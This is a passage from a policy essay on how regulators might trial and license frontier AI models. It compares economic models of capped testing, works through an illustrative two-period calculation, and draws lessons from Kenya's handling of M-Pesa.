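Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that society learns through use, but in their model small tests are disproportionately informative. The chance of learning something is

(number of users in the test ÷ number needed to be certain) to the power α, where α is less than 1

If certainty requires testing the whole population and α is 0.5, a test on 5 per cent of people succeeds 22 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in Gans's model. If testing 5 per cent of people is enough for certainty, the test always succeeds. How many people must be tested for certainty is the same question Fisher and Hanemann asked about the number of wells, and nobody has measured the answer for AI.

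Guerreiro and colleagues then ask whether a regulator could make developers pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a model would earn its developer 1 million dollars and has a 10 per cent chance of doing 20 million in damage, so the expected damage is 2 million. A developer that puts the chance at only 1 per cent expects to pay 200,000, so it releases the model. A developer that puts the chance at 10 per cent may also release it if it has only 5 million to lose, because it then expects to pay at most 500,000. Charging in advance does not solve the problem of optimism, because the right charge depends on what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

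Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend that when the risk is uncertain, the regulator should cap the number of users in a first test, then either approve the model or order its withdrawal. In the first version of their study (2023), they concluded that neither testing nor approval was enough, and that cheap compulsory tests combined with liability came close to the best outcome. In the new version, capped testing followed by approval achieves the best outcome without liability.

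This result is less impressive than it sounds, because they measure welfare by the regulator's own beliefs. A regulator in their model therefore cannot refuse out of mistaken fear, as Nigeria's central bank arguably did. The result also holds only if officials can reverse a release. If they can't, a trial is not an option, and the regulator must approve or forbid the AI model at the start.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, is cited as a real example of a capped test. But a company that admits only organisations it trusts learns little about what criminals would do with the model.

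A developer may also learn things that officials cannot see. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that does best in the worst case, when the regulator does not know what the developer will learn or how quickly. Their answer is a fixed fee and a hard cap on development, with no further tax below the cap. This protects against a developer whose confidence grows with every quiet month by just enough to continue, when a regulator with the same information would stop. A tax that rises steadily with development can fail badly against such a developer. The regulator can raise the cap over time, but only when it has learned something itself, not just because the developer is confident.

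### A two-period example

The example below is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses these quantities:

- B = 1, the benefit of the system in each period at full scale;
- p = 0.1, the chance that the system is harmful;
- L = 20, the loss in each period at full scale if it is harmful;
- c = 0.05, the scale of a trial in the first period;
- q, the chance that officials learn the truth by the end of the first period;
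- r, the chance that they can then stop a harmful system.

A period at full scale is worth B − pL = −1 on average and a refusal is worth 0, so officials who expect to learn nothing should refuse.

In an open-ended trial, the system runs at 5 per cent of full scale and then grows to full scale unless officials learn that it is harmful and stop it. This is worth

(1 + c)(B − pL) + pqr(L − B)

The first part, −1.05, is the average result if nobody intervenes. The second part is the average gain from intervening. Stopping a harmful system saves 19 (the loss of 20 minus the benefit of 1), and officials do this with probability p × q × r. If qr is 0.9, the gain is 1.71 and the trial is worth 0.66. If qr is 0.3, the gain is 0.57 and the trial is worth −0.48. The trial beats a refusal when qr is above about 0.55.

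The cap matters too. With qr at 0.9, a release at full scale from the start would be worth −0.29.

Officials who are likely to learn little have a better option, a permission that lapses after the first period unless someone has shown that the system is safe. This is worth

c(B − pL) + (1 − p)qB

or 0.22 when q is 0.3. Most of the time officials learn nothing and the public loses the benefits of a system that was probably safe. But the system never reaches full scale on the strength of ignorance.

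If officials can learn as much from laboratory tests as from a trial, they can skip the trial and allow a release only after the tests show that the system is safe. This policy is worth (1 − p)qB, or 0.27, provided the tests do no harm.

These results assume that a trial at 5 per cent of full scale does 5 per cent of the damage. If one small release can cause the whole loss, the first period is worth cB − pL = −1.95 instead of −0.05. The value of the open-ended trial then falls to −1.24, even when qr is 0.9. Perfect learning and a perfect off switch would raise it only to −1.05, because the loss may come before anyone has learned anything.

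| Rule | Assumption | Value when p = 10% | Beats a refusal if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0 | – |
| Open-ended trial | qr = 0.9 | 0.66 | 27% |
| Open-ended trial | qr = 0.3 | −0.48 | 7% |
| Permission that lapses | q = 0.3 | 0.22 | 27% |
| Laboratory test before release | q = 0.3 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Open-ended trial, small release can cause the whole loss | qr = 0.9 | −1.24 | 5% |

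A lapsing permission is a poor choice for a system that is probably worth having. If the chance of harm is 2 per cent, the lapsing permission is worth 0.32 at q = 0.3, while the open-ended trial is worth 0.74 at qr = 0.3. Kenya's officials thought M-Pesa was low-risk, so omitting an expiry date from their letter was less careless than it looks. The FRONTIER Act's bans expire, so they also favour use when officials are unsure. This is sensible only if the average frontier model does more good than harm.

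The operator also has to stop when the permission lapses. If it might ignore the lapse and grow to full scale anyway, the permission beats a refusal only when officials have at least an 83 per cent chance of stopping the system. Kenya's yearly authorisations continue if the central bank is slow to decide, so in practice a trial can run indefinitely even if officials learn nothing from it.

The example also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, which it may not do if an equally capable foreign model is available.

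### Caps, visibility, reversibility and speed

The table places mobile money and AI on the example's terms.

| | M-Pesa, 2007–2008 | Model on its developer's computers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a cap can limit | Size of each payment | Number of users | Nothing after publication |
| What officials can detect | Missing money | Abilities that tests reveal; misuse in company records | Abilities that tests reveal |
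| How they can stop it | Order to Safaricom; unrealistic by late 2008 | Order to the developer | They cannot recall the copies |
| What changes during a trial | Number of customers | Customers and the model itself | Versions that users modify |

Kenya capped the size of each payment but not the number of customers, which passed 5 million within two years, so it did not run a small trial in the sense of the example. A cap on users would limit the harm from an AI model that gives bad medical advice, because a tenth of the users would mean roughly a tenth of the harm. It would do much less against a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

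Officials should therefore learn about different harms in different ways. Bad advice and overreliance appear mainly in use, as Gans assumes, and a cap can contain them while officials watch. But a cap cannot contain a weapon that kills thousands, so officials have to find that danger through laboratory tests, which is closer to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume. In the example, q would then be the quality of those tests. That quality may be low, since METR was not confident that its own review would have detected a higher risk at Anthropic.

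Releasing a model that stays on its developer's computers is easier to reverse than general talk of irreversible AI suggests. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 within hours. That advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights. Once a developer publishes them, r is close to 0, and the open-ended trial is worth about −1.05 however much officials learn.

AI also changes much faster than mobile money did. In November 2026 METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would double 25 times in the 90 months Kenya took to get from its letter to its 2014 regulations, growing by a factor of more than 33 million. This is not a forecast, and a model that can do a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous, but AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to follow Kenya's timetable.

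Kenya's reporting schedule holds up better. The first monthly return arrived three months after the launch, which would be less than one doubling. But the central bank took 21 months to start checking idle balances and complaints, which would be almost six doublings, or a factor of 57.

In the example, speed makes learning less useful because officials study one model and then face its successor. Suppose there is only a 60 per cent chance that what they learned still holds. Then qr falls from 0.9 to 0.54, and the value of the trial falls from 0.66 to slightly less than that of a refusal.

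### M-Pesa as an argument about AI

Commentators often present M-Pesa as proof that regulators should hold back. *How Kenya can strike right balance in AI strategy*, a lawyer's opinion article in Mwanaspoti, credits the central bank with a "regulatory sandbox approach" that let M-Pesa grow while officials monitored it and adapted the rules. It applies this lesson to AI, recommending sandboxes and flexible policies for Kenya.

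M-Pesa had no end date and no customer limit, so it was not in a sandbox. The advice is still reasonable for the uses the article discusses, in health care, farming and schools. A county could try an AI crop adviser with a few hundred farmers, compare their harvests and switch it off, so c would be small and both q and r fairly high. The article does not cover models that could cause a catastrophe in a single use, and M-Pesa offers no evidence about them.

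Financial Nigeria's *The test-and-learn approach* draws a general lesson about new markets and doesn't mention AI. It uses M-Pesa to argue that experiments keep failures "small, early, and informative". But it also reports that M-Pesa had one million users within nine months and four million within 18, so a failure at that point would have been neither small nor early. Because M-Pesa did not fail, it is a poor test of whether Kenya could have contained a failure. Kenya's experience does support the World Bank's warnings, repeated in the article, that this approach takes a lot of a regulator's resources and is hard to apply evenly to competitors.

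Brookings' *Boosting transformational technology* (2017) makes the general case more carefully. It recommends that regulators understand an innovation's risks and agree on precautions at the start, which is roughly what Kenya's officials did about customers' money. But it counts phone credit among M-Pesa's successes, describing loans "at affordable rates" without mentioning the borrowers who were struggling to repay. Anyone who measured success by access to finance could easily miss that harm.

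Cenfri's *Regulating with AI* (2026) is about regulators' use of AI in their own work, such as summarising documents, detecting scam websites and forecasting bad loans. It tells African financial regulators that "watch-and-learn", long a prudent way to manage risk, may no longer be the best approach to AI, and quotes a former American bank regulator who sees as much danger in moving too slowly as in moving too fast. Because this advice concerns regulators' own use of AI, it is not an argument against provisional tolerance or for light rules on AI companies.

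Its advice is still relevant to oversight. Cenfri warns that regulators who do not engage with AI will lack the skills to supervise markets that use it, and suggests that many begin with small, low-risk projects. In the example's terms, these projects are an inexpensive way to raise q, and a regulator can run them without giving any company permission. They will help most with supervising banks that use AI. Officials who have only used a model to summarise board minutes will still know little about whether it could help someone break into a power station. To find that out, they need access to the model and people who know how to attack it.
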